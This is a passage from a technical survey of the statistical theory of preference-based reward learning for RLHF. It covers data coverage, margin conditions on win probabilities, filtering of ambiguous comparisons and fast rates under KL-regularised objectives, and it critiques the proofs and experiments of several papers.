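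Theorem 3.10 shows that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable. If K ≥ 2, d > 6 and n is large enough, every method has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times K·√(d/n) over problems where the best policy's coefficient is at most K. In the construction, each prompt has three responses, and only a share 2/K² of the comparisons involve one that may or may not be the best. The useful sample size is therefore about n/K², so raising K from 2 to 20 requires a hundred times as many comparisons for the same regret. For rewards of bounded size, this lower bound matches the upper bound up to constants. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, for fixed datasets outside preference learning, coverage usually limits what one can learn more than model complexity does.

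Pessimism requires extra computation, because the method has to solve a worst-case problem as well as fit a reward. Wu and colleagues avoid the extra computation on their KL-penalised objective, where the greedy policy has its own guarantee without pessimism. Their bound still contains a coverage coefficient, so the guarantee still depends on an assumption about the data's coverage.

### General reward classes

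For rewards that are not linear there is no covariance matrix of features to invert. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the confidence ellipsoid with a set that makes sense for any reward class:

1. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed tolerance of the maximum.
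3. For each policy, take the reward function in this set that is least favourable to it, relative to a reference policy. Choose the policy with the highest such value.

The coverage coefficient changes accordingly. For a candidate reward r, let e = r* − r be its error. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives the coefficient in terms of prompts and responses, as the largest value over the class of

(mean of e(x, y) − e(x, y′), with y from the target policy and y′ from the reference policy) / (root-mean-square of the same difference over the compared pairs),

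or zero if every such value is negative. A large coefficient means that some reward function in the class agrees with the true one on the data but undervalues the target policy. The regret against the target is at most proportional to this coefficient divided by √n, times a factor for the complexity of the class and the inverse of the curvature constant. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues recover the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward and that all its members are bounded.

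If the target policy is the reference policy, the coefficient is zero. A developer who uses the policy that generated the data as the reference will therefore, with high probability, get a policy at least as good as that one, however poor the coverage is elsewhere. The third step is the main obstacle. Zhan and colleagues say it is computationally hard in general and suggest turning the constraint into a penalty term in practice.

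If the class contains every possible function, the coefficient can be as large as the square root of a density ratio, the largest factor by which the target policy makes a response more likely than the data do. This ratio can be very large for long responses. If the policy is 1.1 times as likely as the data to produce each of 100 successive tokens, the ratio for the whole response is about 13,800. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of single steps is not enough in general when raters compare whole sequences, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. In their construction, the regret stays above a constant for any amount of data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more favorable result from 2025, in which a regression turns scores for whole sequences into step-by-step rewards, and the amount of data needed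 depends only on single-step coverage. That result applies to numerical scores, so the lower bound for comparisons still holds.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses a stricter measure called connectivity. For two reward functions in the class, the mean squared difference between their reward gaps on the training pairs is divided by the same quantity on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of the two functions. With one prompt, a separate reward for each response and a test that weights all pairs equally, connectivity is a rescaled spectral gap, equal to 1 for the full four-response design and 0.29 for the chain.

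They apply it to a common way of building preference data, where a developer samples N responses, picks the best and pairs it with one of the others. A larger N makes the preferences clearer but concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs. If the rejected response is drawn independently, the comparison graph approaches a star around the best response. If it is independently drawn as the worst of N, the graph approaches a single line between the best and worst responses. This is more damaging because every response in the middle drops out of the comparisons.

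In the synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, larger N gave higher accuracy when comparisons were few. From 8,192 comparisons upwards, N = 2 was at least as good as larger values, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts, the advantage of larger N also shrank with more data, but small N never overtook it. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the UltraFeedback test pairs were not spread evenly over the possible responses, so connectivity may have mattered less. The synthetic result is therefore better evidence for the theory, and it remains uncertain how much connectivity matters on real data.

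### Checking coverage in practice

With fixed features, coverage is the easiest assumption to check, and the check needs no labels, so a developer can run it before paying any raters. The developer passes both responses of each planned pair through the frozen language model, records the features that feed the reward layer, and subtracts one response's features from the other's. These differences give Σ, and an eigenvalue near zero indicates a direction that the comparisons barely cover. The developer then samples responses from a policy of interest, averages their features over prompts, subtracts v to get m, and computes the coefficient √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m). A policy with a coefficient of 5 needs 25 times as many comparisons as one with a coefficient of 1 for the same bound.

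The best policy is unknown, so its coefficient cannot be computed directly. The developer can compute the coefficient for the initial model, the current policy, or responses written by experts. Because m is an average, errors on different prompts can cancel, so a small coefficient does not mean that the reward is accurate on every prompt.

If coverage is poor, the same matrix can help choose further comparisons. Zhu and colleagues propose labelling the pair with the largest uᵀΣ⁻¹u. In the four-response chain, that pair is A and D, and giving it the same share of the comparisons as each of the other pairs in the chain raises λ₂ from 0.20 to 0.50.

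All of this becomes less reliable when reward training also changes the features. A covariance matrix from the pretrained model then describes the wrong feature space, and one from the trained model depends on the labels being checked. Zhu and colleagues analyse nonlinear rewards by replacing the features with the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters. Their error bound then has an extra term that depends on how nonlinear the reward is and does not vanish as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it. The matrix also uses gradients at the true parameters, which are unknown, so in practice one has to use the fitted parameters instead.

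Connectivity does not require features, but computing it requires searching over all pairs of networks in the class. Comparing a few reward models can reveal poor coverage but cannot establish good coverage. If two models agree on the training pairs but disagree strongly on the final policy's responses, the ratio of their disagreement on the pairs to their disagreement on the responses is a small upper bound on connectivity, so coverage is poor. If several models agree on both, coverage may still be poor, because the models may share the same mistake.

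The other difficulty is that training changes the policy. Good coverage of the initial model's responses implies little about coverage of the policy's responses after thousands of steps of training for higher scores. Zhu and colleagues connect their greedy example to a 2022 observation by Gao and colleagues that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy optimises a fitted reward. They also see their analysis as a reason for the usual penalty on moving away from the initial model. The penalty limits drift on average, but it can still allow large changes on rare kinds of response. If a style makes up 0.1% of the data and half of the final policy's output, the density ratio for that style is 500 even if nothing else has changed. The developer therefore has to repeat the calculation on fresh samples from the current policy, and collect new comparisons if the coefficient has grown.

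## Clear preferences and the margin condition

Good coverage keeps a reward model's errors small on the responses the final policy may choose, but some error always remains. An error affects the choice only if it changes which response scores highest. Suppose there are two responses and each fitted score may be off by up to 1. If the better response is worth 3 more than the other, it still scores highest. If it is worth only 0.1 more, the errors can reverse the order, but choosing the worse response loses only 0.1 in reward. The margin condition limits how often the best response is nearly tied with another, and combining that limit with this pattern gives a bound on regret.

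### The condition in win probabilities and in rewards

Luo and colleagues state the condition in terms of win probabilities. Take the best response to each prompt and compare it with some other response. For every t between 0 and 1/2, the share of prompts on which the best response's win probability is within t of 1/2 must satisfy

share ≤ c · t^a, where a = α/(1 − α).

Here c is a constant, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear preferences are. At α = 0 the exponent a is zero, so the condition always holds if c is at least 1. At α = 0.5 the permitted share shrinks in proportion to t. At α = 0.9 it shrinks like t⁹, so halving t divides it by 512. Luo and colleagues give an example in which the win probability of the best response is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. This probability is within 0.1 of 1/2 on 20% of prompts and within 0.05 on 10%, so the condition holds with α = 0.5 and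 c = 2.

The margin condition also limits the share of prompts with small reward gaps. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so any prompt with a reward gap of at most t has a win probability within t/4 of 1/2. By the margin condition, the share of such prompts is at most c · (t/4)^a. The same argument works for Thurstone's model with a different constant.

The number of responses also affects the bound. Regret depends on the closest rival, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If the condition holds for each rival separately, one has to add up the shares over all rivals, and with K responses this can multiply the constant by K − 1. The paper's lemma omits this factor. The factor is 1 with two responses, but with thousands of possible responses it can make the bound useless.

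### From reward error to regret

Let g(x) be the true reward gap between the best response and its closest rival, and let E(x) be the sum of the absolute errors in the fitted rewards of the best response and the response the policy chose. If the policy chose wrongly, the loss is the true reward difference between those two responses. The errors must have been large enough to cancel this difference, so the loss is at most E(x). The loss is also at least g(x), because every other response falls short of the best one by at least that much.

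Now pick a threshold τ and split the prompts by the size of the error:

- If E(x) is at most τ, a mistake costs at most τ and can happen only where g(x) is at most τ. By the margin condition, the share of such prompts is at most C·τ^a, where C is the constant for reward gaps. These prompts add at most C·τ^(1+a) to the regret.
- If E(x) is above τ, the loss is at most E(x), which is less than E(x)²/τ. These prompts add at most ε²/τ, where ε² is the average of E(x)².

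The total is smallest, up to a constant, when the two terms are equal. This gives

regret ≤ 2 · C^(1/(2+a)) · (ε²)^((1+a)/(2+a)),

and (1 + a)/(2 + a) equals 1/(2 − α). Since ε² is at most twice the squared reward error that Luo and colleagues use, regret is bounded by a constant times that squared error to the power 1/(2 − α). The argument comes from classification, where Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, used it to bound the extra mistakes of a rule that predicts a label from an estimated probability.

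In the August 2025 version of their paper, Luo and colleagues give the exponent as 1/(3 − 2α), which is smaller and so makes the bound weaker. For prompts with large errors, their proof uses the largest possible reward where the argument above uses E(x), so these prompts contribute a multiple of ε²/τ² instead of ε²/τ. If τ is 0.05 and rewards go up to 5, a prompt with an error just above 0.05 is counted about a hundred times too heavily.

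The proof has two smaller slips. It assumes that a mistake on a nearly tied prompt causes a loss of at most τ, but with three or more responses, the policy may pick one much worse than the closest rival. Splitting by the size of the error, as above, avoids this. The printed constant also has c in the denominator, which wrongly makes the bound smaller when the margin condition is weaker. Balancing the terms correctly puts c in the numerator.

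| α | a | Standard argument, 1/(2 − α) | Printed theorem, 1/(3 − 2α) | Error small on every prompt, 1/(2 − 2α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 5.00 |

Each entry is the exponent on the squared error. At α = 0.5 and a squared error of 0.0001, ignoring constants, the standard argument bounds the regret by about 0.002 and the printed theorem bounds it by 0.01. If the squared error shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, halving the bound at α = 0.5 takes 2.8 times as many comparisons under the standard exponent and 4 times as many under the printed one. At the neural-network rate n^(−1/7) from the first section, it takes about 1,450 times as many under the standard exponent and 16,400 times as many under the printed one.

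The printed theorem is correct except for its constant, but its bound is weaker than clear preferences allow. Without any margin condition, regret is at most the average of E(x), which is at most ε. This gives an exponent of 0.50, whereas the paper's corollary for this case gives 1/3. The printed theorem also gives 0.50 at α = 0.5, so it improves on the bound without the condition only when α is above 0.5.

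The last column of the table applies when the error is small on every prompt, not just on average. Mistakes then happen only on near-ties, and regret is at most a constant times the error to the power 1 + a. Audibert and Tsybakov point out that average squared error is not suited to proving the best rates under a margin condition. For linear rewards with good coverage in every direction, the error is of order 1/√n on every prompt, so α = 0.5 already gives a fast rate, with regret of order 1/n, without a KL penalty.

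### How large α can be

If the best response depends on the prompt, some prompts must lie near the point where it changes. Suppose a single number x between 0 and 1 describes the prompt, all values are equally likely, and response A is better than B by 4(x − 0.5). The gap between A and B is then at most t for a fraction t/2 of prompts, so a = 1 and α = 0.5.

Audibert and Tsybakov prove a general version. If the probability is a smooth function of the input (β ≥ 1 in their notation), the input density is bounded away from zero, and the probability crosses 1/2 inside the range of inputs, then a cannot exceed 1. The corresponding limit on Luo and colleagues' parameter α is 0.5. Luo and colleagues also assume smooth rewards and continuously distributed prompts. If β ≥ 1 and the density is bounded away from zero, the printed theorem therefore cannot improve on the bound that holds without a margin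 condition, unless the best response never switches. The standard argument still raises the exponent from 0.50 to as much as 0.67. α can be larger if few prompts lie near the switch, for example because prompts fall into separate groups with a clear best response in each.

The most favourable case is a hard margin, where no win probability lies within Δ of 1/2. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, assume this about a human teacher who judges single actions as good or bad. If the teacher is right at least 80% of the time, Δ is about 0.3. The algorithm estimates the probability of a "good" verdict and rounds it to a yes or no, so once the estimate is accurate enough, rounding removes the remaining error. The number of questions to the teacher then does not depend on how close to optimal the final policy has to be. A hard margin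 satisfies the condition of Luo and colleagues for every α below 1, but the constant is Δ^(−a), which is about 51,000 when Δ = 0.3 and α = 0.9.

Paraphrases are the main obstacle to meeting the margin condition for language models. A good answer usually has many paraphrases that are almost as good, so the gap between the best response and the next best is nearly always small. The condition can then fail even though choosing the wrong paraphrase barely lowers the quality of the answer. Audibert and Tsybakov exclude exact ties from their condition because choosing either of two equally good options does no harm, whereas Luo and colleagues include them. Treating near-equivalent answers as one response would help, but someone has to decide which answers are equivalent.

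Mohri and Zhong (2026) also discuss near-synonyms in *Mind the Gap*, but their margin is a gap in scores that the training objective requires, not a property of people's preferences. They prove that without such a margin, a low training loss gives no useful guarantee on ranking errors for model classes that must give some pairs of responses almost equal scores. The proof uses one such pair, in which one response is always preferred. A model that scores both responses zero has almost the lowest loss in the class but counts as ranking the pair wrongly. However, their ranking error counts reversing two near-synonyms as a full mistake, while regret counts only the reward lost. Mohri and Zhong also argue that requiring the same margin on every pair forces artificial differences between the scores of synonyms.

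### Whether win probabilities can confirm the condition

Luo and colleagues call the condition "practical and verifiable through estimated winning probabilities", in contrast to assumptions about the unknown reward. But Pukdee and colleagues, in their general study of comparison data, say it is unclear how to evaluate the margin in practice because the target score is never observed.

It takes many labels to estimate a win probability precisely when a pair is nearly tied. For a probability near 0.5, a standard error of 0.02 requires 0.25/0.02², or 625 labels. Doing this for one pair on each of 1,000 prompts takes 625,000 labels, and a true win probability of 0.53 would still be hard to tell from 0.50.

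The right pair to compare is also hard to find, because the condition concerns the best response, which nobody knows in advance. Ordinary preference datasets contain pairs that a developer happened to sample, so they provide little information about the top two of all possible responses. If the candidates' rewards are independent and spread evenly over a range of 3, the top two are within 0.1 of each other on 7% of prompts with two candidates and on 42% with 16. In both cases α is 0.5, but the constant is eight times as large with 16 candidates.

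The parameter α describes what happens as t approaches zero, which no finite dataset can show. Suppose accurate measurements put 30% of prompts within 0.1 of 1/2. The condition can still hold with α = 0.5 if c is at least 3, or with α = 0.9 if c is at least 300 million. At these minimum values of c, α = 0.5 allows up to 15% of prompts within 0.05 of 1/2, and α = 0.9 allows up to 0.06%. More labels could therefore distinguish the two, but any check stops at some smallest t. If 0.1% of prompts are exact ties, the condition as Luo and colleagues print it fails for every α above zero, and an ordinary sample would hardly reveal those ties. Data can refute a particular pair of c and α, but they can't confirm that the pair holds for all t or rule out a value of α for every c.

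Fortunately, the regret bound does not require the limit. The derivation uses the condition at a single threshold, so one can replace C·τ^a with S(τ), the share of prompts whose top two responses differ by at most τ:

regret ≤ τ · S(τ) + ε²/τ.

With ε² = 0.001, τ = 0.1 and S(τ) = 8%, the bound is 0.018, compared with 0.032 without margin information. This version replaces two unknown parameters with one share, S(τ), that a developer could try to estimate. The developer still has to find the top two responses and bound ε².

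Using a fitted reward model to estimate the share needs far fewer labels but can be circular. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and found average margins between 8.8 and 11.3. Taken literally, a margin of 8.8 means that people would prefer the lower-scored response about once in 6,600 comparisons, yet the models ranked only 74% to 82% of their test pairs correctly. The test labels came from another reward model, so this accuracy is not directly comparable with the predicted rate, but margins of this size are poor evidence that human preferences are nearly unanimous.

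### What repeated labels can establish

A cheaper approach is to have several raters judge each pair and report how often they agree. If a pair has win probability p and two raters judge it independently, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)².

The average agreement rate thus determines the average squared distance of the win probability from 1/2, but not how many pairs are nearly tied. If raters agree on 75% of pairs, every pair might have a split of about 0.85 to 0.15, which would be a comfortable hard margin. But half of the pairs could instead be unanimous and the other half coin flips.

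The agreement rate between raters limits the share of near-ties. If raters agree with probability A on average, at most a share 2(1 − A) of the pairs can be exact ties, which is 50% for A = 0.75 and 20% for A = 0.9. The share of pairs with win probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 is at most 52% for A = 0.75 and 21% for A = 0.9. High agreement therefore rules out many near-ties, but moderate agreement still allows about half the pairs to be near-ties.

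A third rater per pair adds no information about the distribution of win probabilities. Two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p) and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), so both rates depend only on the average of p(1 − p) across pairs. In both scenarios with 75% agreement, three raters are unanimous on 62.5% of pairs. Four or more raters do help. With five, a 3–2 split occurs on 16% of pairs in the first scenario and 31% in the second, and 500 pairs are enough to distinguish the two. A small sample with four or more raters per pair is therefore more useful for checking the margin than a second rating of every pair.

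These calculations treat raters as independent draws from one population, and they describe only the pairs in the sample. To learn about the margin condition, a developer would have to sample pairs from the strongest candidates for each prompt.

### The label-ambiguity experiment

Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of unclear preferences in a simulation. Each prompt was a random point with ten coordinates and had two possible responses. One response's reward was a sine function of the prompt, and the other's was the negative of that value. They trained a neural network with depth 4 and width 64 on 16,384 comparisons, with another 8,192 for evaluation. In each run, they redrew the win probabilities of 10% to 80% of these comparisons at random between 0.4 and 0.6, but left the test data unchanged.

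Regret rose and varied more between runs as the share of redrawn comparisons increased. This happened under both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, and with two other reward functions. The results appear only as plots, so one cannot read off a rate to compare with either exponent.

The experiment supports the claim that ambiguous labels are harmful, but it does not vary α. Each response wins half of the redrawn comparisons on average, so redrawing a share m of all comparisons multiplies every win probability's distance from 1/2 by 1 − m. With m = 0.8, a response that truly wins 90% of the time wins 58% of the training comparisons. It still wins more often than it loses, so a flexible enough model would eventually choose it. The permitted share of near-ties grows by a factor of (1 − m)^(−a), which changes c but not α. In the clean data, α is already at most 0.5 for almost any draw of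 the weights, because the preference shifts smoothly from one response to the other as the prompt varies.

Regret is higher because the labels carry less information. Recognising the better response takes at least 1/(1 − m)² times as many labels, or 25 times as many at m = 0.8. The 16,384 comparisons then identify the better response no more reliably than about 650 clean ones would. These artificial near-ties differ from real ones because the experiment replaced a clear preference with noise, whereas a 55% win rate on a real pair reflects the reward.

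The synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues comes closer to changing the margin. They kept the order of 16 responses to each prompt but replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. The new scores were easier to learn, especially from few comparisons, and the advantage was greatest on pairs whose original gaps were smallest. Spacing the scores evenly changes all the gaps, though, so the result does not separate the effect of near-ties from the effect of the overall spread.

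### Why near-ties are informative

Near-ties make it hard to choose the better response, but they are the best comparisons for measuring how much better it is. The table shows this for a single pair under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Win probability | Reward gap | Labels for a 95% chance that the majority is right | Labels to measure the gap with standard error 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | about 270 | 65 |
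| 0.75 | 1.10 | 9 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1 | 337 |

At a preference probability of 0.95, one label usually identifies the better response, but measuring the reward gap takes hundreds. In the limit α → 1, which Luo and colleagues describe as noiseless, the better response always wins, so comparisons give the order of the responses but not the distances between them. The regret theorem looks best in this limit, but larger gaps also reduce the curvature constant, which raises the bound on the reward error. Raising α while holding the reward error fixed therefore makes the guarantee look better than it is.

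Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, find a similar effect when the uncertainty is about facts. In their model, an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and knows the probability that "yes" is correct in each case. For example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. An optimal doctor treats whenever the probability of a heart attack exceeds a threshold c, which depends on how bad it is to treat a healthy patient compared with missing a sick one. If every diagnosis is certain, all doctors make the same decisions whatever their c, so the observer cannot learn it. Otherwise, the observer needs on the order of 1/(p_c·ε) decisions to learn c to within ε, where p_c is the density of cases near the threshold, so more decisions are needed when such cases are rarer.

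The number grows like 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as it does for noisy comparisons, because the doctor's choices contain no random noise. In both settings, obvious cases give little information about the strength of a preference. This matters more for a policy that weighs reward against a KL penalty than for one that picks the top-scoring response, because the first needs the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

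### Filtering out ambiguous pairs

Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous samples. This does not make the margin condition true, because the condition concerns the prompts and responses that the policy will face, which deleting training pairs does not change. If developers also filter the test set, measured regret may fall only because the hard cases are missing.

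The main benefit is that each remaining label identifies the better response more reliably, which helps most when labels are scarce. In their study of best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues find a similar benefit from using sampling to make pairs clearer. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with N = 2, with a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses.

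One drawback of keeping only clear preferences is that it changes the reward scale. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs and records one label for each. If each rater prefers the first response with probability p, the pair is kept with a label for the first response with probability p³ and for the second with probability (1 − p)³. The odds among kept pairs are the cube of the original odds, so every reward gap triples. A gap of 1, or a win probability of 0.73, becomes a gap of 3, or 0.95. The Bradley–Terry model still fits and the order is unchanged, but a KL penalty of the same size has a third of its intended strength relative to the reward. The filter also works poorly on ties, since a quarter of exact ties pass it with a random label. By comparison, 41% of pairs with a win probability of 0.73 pass, and 86% of those with 0.95.

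Best-of-N sampling also changes the scale. When the rejected response is an independent draw, the gap that the reward model learns grows linearly with N. Each increase of N by one adds about 0.59 to the gap between a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the median. The wide gaps in such data come from how the developer built the pairs and are not evidence of strong human preferences.

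Filtering also reduces coverage. Suppose four responses have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and raters compare all six pairs equally often. If the developer drops every pair with a reward gap below 2, the remaining three pairs form a chain, which had the smallest spectral gap of the designs in the previous section. Raters no longer compare the two best responses directly, and estimating the reward gap between them through the worst response takes about 12 times as many labels as a direct comparison.

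Pukdee and colleagues observed this kind of loss in their general study. In one synthetic experiment, they varied how often the rejected response was poor, which makes a comparison easy, or good, which makes it hard. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. They found a similar pattern when they compared public datasets. Models trained on HH-RLHF had larger average margins than models trained on SHP (10.8 against 8.8), but HH-RLHF had about a fifth of SHP's connectivity to the UltraFeedback test pairs, and its models were less accurate (74.0% against 78.4%). The comparison covers only four datasets on different subjects, so it is weak evidence about filtering in particular, but it shows that larger margins do not guarantee a more accurate model.

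A developer can often get much of the benefit without deleting any pairs. If ten raters split 6 to 4, maximum likelihood can use all ten votes to estimate a reward gap of about 0.4. Replacing the votes with one majority label loses the size of the gap, and dropping the pair loses the comparison as well. Extra labels are most useful on close pairs of strong responses, because the policy has to choose between them.

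Mohri and Zhong also keep close pairs, but require a smaller score difference when two responses are similar in meaning. In their experiments on two public datasets, this method won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text. However, responses with similar meanings can still differ greatly in reward. For example, two solutions to a problem may differ in a single digit, and raters who check the answer will still strongly prefer the correct one.

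## Fast rates from a KL penalty instead of a margin

If a policy always picks the top-scoring response, a tiny error in the scores can change its choice when two responses are nearly tied, which is why the margin condition limits near-ties. In RLHF, though, developers usually train the language model on a different objective, which penalises it for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy for that objective spreads its probability over several responses and changes gradually as the rewards change, so regret on this objective can fall at the fast rate however many near-ties there are.

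### The penalised objective and its best policy

Let π_ref be the reference policy and let β > 0 be the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = (average of r(x, y) when π draws y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The full objective averages this over prompts. One formula gives the best policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

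where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one is better by 0.1. The best policy chooses the better one with probability 0.525 if β = 1, 0.73 if β = 0.1 and 0.99995 if β = 0.01.

Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes Z(x) but not the policy, so comparisons don't need to determine this constant. The policy does depend on the scale of the rewards relative to β, because only r/β enters the formula. Direct preference optimization inverts the formula to compute rewards from a policy.

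### Why small errors cost so little

Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). If we substitute this into the objective, the reference policy cancels and

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Any policy's loss on the penalised objective is therefore exactly β times its KL divergence from the best policy.

Now suppose the developer fits r + e instead of r, where e is the error, and puts the fitted reward into the formula. To see what e costs, add it gradually, as λe with λ going from 0 to 1. Differentiating the KL divergence shows that the loss grows at the rate λ · Var_λ(e)/β, where Var_λ(e) is the variance of the error across responses from the policy for r + λe. If the errors are small compared with β, this policy hardly changes along the way and the variance stays nearly constant. Summing over λ then contributes a factor of 1/2:

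loss ≈ Var(e)/(2β).

A reward error with a standard deviation of 0.05 at β = 0.1 lowers the KL-regularized objective by about 0.0125. Halving the error reduces this loss to a quarter, about 0.003.

This derivation needs no assumption about the gap between the best response and the next. Suppose A is better than B by 0.01, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.01. The policy that picks the top score loses 0.01. At β = 0.1, the penalised policy gives A a probability of 0.475 instead of the 0.525 it would give under the true reward, a loss of 0.0005. If the gap and the error are both ten times smaller, the loss falls tenfold for the top-score policy and a hundredfold for the penalised one.

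The approximation fails once the errors exceed β, but a cruder bound still holds. The loss is at most the average of −e under the best policy plus the average of e under the fitted one, so if the errors are at most s in size, the loss is at most 2s. Up to constants, the loss is therefore at most the smaller of s and s²/β. If s shrinks like 1/√n, the bound falls at the slow rate of 1/√n until s reaches β, and at the fast rate of 1/n afterwards.

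*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Liu, 2026) proves the same identity for problems with many steps, where the rewards are known and the learner has to estimate how actions change the state. In Liu's simulations, the loss first fell like 1/√N and then like 1/N, where N is the number of samples per state and action. At N = 1,000,000, a variance formula of the same kind matched the measured loss to within 2.1% on seven problems. These simulations support the algebra but don't test how accurate reward models are.

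### How many comparisons it takes

Heyang Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to use this quadratic loss to prove a fast rate for RLHF. Earlier work had analysed the same objective with the cruder bound and obtained the slow rate. Their key lemma bounds the loss by the mean squared error divided by β, under a policy somewhere between the best and the fitted one. (The lemma's first line is an equality that lacks the factor λ, but the inequality that the proof uses is correct.)

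The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, rewards between 0 and B, and a reward class that contains the true reward. The reference policy must also cover every response, with a coefficient D². The method has two stages:

1. Raters compare responses from the reference policy. A number of order e^B · D²/β² is enough to bring the reward error below β on every response.
2. The developer fits a policy, uses it to draw new responses, and collects a further number of order e^B/(βε), where ε is the target loss.

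Both numbers also contain a factor logarithmic in the size of the reward class. After the first stage, the fitted policy's probabilities are within a constant factor of those of every policy the lemma might involve, so the new comparisons cover the responses those policies produce. Coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each stage takes 10,000 comparisons, leaving out the common factors. A bound that multiplied D² by 1/(βε) would require a million.

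Heyang Zhao and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least on the order of 1/(βε) or 1/ε² comparisons, whichever is smaller, times the logarithmic factor. When the target ε is above β, 1/ε² is smaller, so the penalty doesn't improve the rate.

Wu and colleagues remove the second stage and put the maximum-likelihood reward directly into the formula. This works because, with rewards between 0 and 1, no candidate for the best policy can make a response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. Data from the reference policy therefore cover all the candidates to some extent. However, this factor grows quickly as β shrinks, from 2.7 at β = 1 to 22,000 at β = 0.1. In the theorem for fixed data, the exponential constant from the first section is about 80 billion at β = 0.1, before the factors for coverage, the reward class and 1/ε.

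Their simulations are more encouraging. With six responses and five-dimensional features, the greedy method's regret grew about as fast as that of methods that add an exploration bonus, and ended slightly higher. But all runs used β = 1, so they don't show whether the exponential factor actually appears in the regret when β is smaller.

Pessimism avoids this factor. Qingyue Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract a confidence width from each estimated reward before using the formula. With high probability, every adjusted estimate is then at or below the true reward, so every error is negative or zero. Gradually adding these errors to the true rewards shifts probability away from the most underestimated responses, so the mean squared error is largest at the start, under the best policy.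 The data therefore need to cover only the best policy. The main theorem is for numerical ratings, and an extension handles comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) finds the exact rate, up to logarithmic factors, for ratings with S prompts, A responses and a separate reward for each combination. Let C* be the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy. With n ratings, the loss is of order √(SAC*/n) until n reaches about SAC*/β², and of order SAC*/(βn) after that. If SAC* = 1,000, the fast rate starts at about 100,000 ratings for β = 0.1 and 10 million for β = 0.01.

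| Source | Feedback | Number needed for a penalised loss of ε | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyang Zhao and colleagues | Comparisons in two stages | e^B · (D²/β² + 1/(βε)) | Every response |
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed comparisons | e^(2/β) · C/(βε) | The reference policy |
| Qingyue Zhao and colleagues | Fixed ratings | D*²/(βε) | The best policy |
| Ji and colleagues | Fixed ratings | SAC*/(βε), for ε below about β | The best policy |

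The table leaves out constants and logarithms. C and D*² are coverage coefficients for the policies in the last column. These coefficients can reintroduce the exponential factor, because C* can be as large as e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

When the system collects its own data, optimism replaces the pessimism used for fixed data. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses estimates that are too high, which makes the mean squared error largest under the fitted policy, the same policy that collects the next data. Its regret over T rounds grows like log T, with a factor of 1/β. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that the logarithm is unavoidable. With K responses, logarithmic growth begins only after about K/β² rounds, and before that every algorithm has worst-case regret of about √(KT). For ten responses,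 it begins after about 1,000 rounds when β = 0.1 and about 100,000 when β = 0.01.

Other penalties also give fast rates. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves one for the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, and the slow rate again returns when the penalty is weak. Qingyue Zhao and colleagues need no coverage coefficient if the χ² divergence replaces the KL divergence. They attribute this to the stronger penalty, which keeps both the best and the fitted policy close to the reference policy, so the weaker assumption comes with a more cautious target.

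### A small penalised loss can still mean low reward

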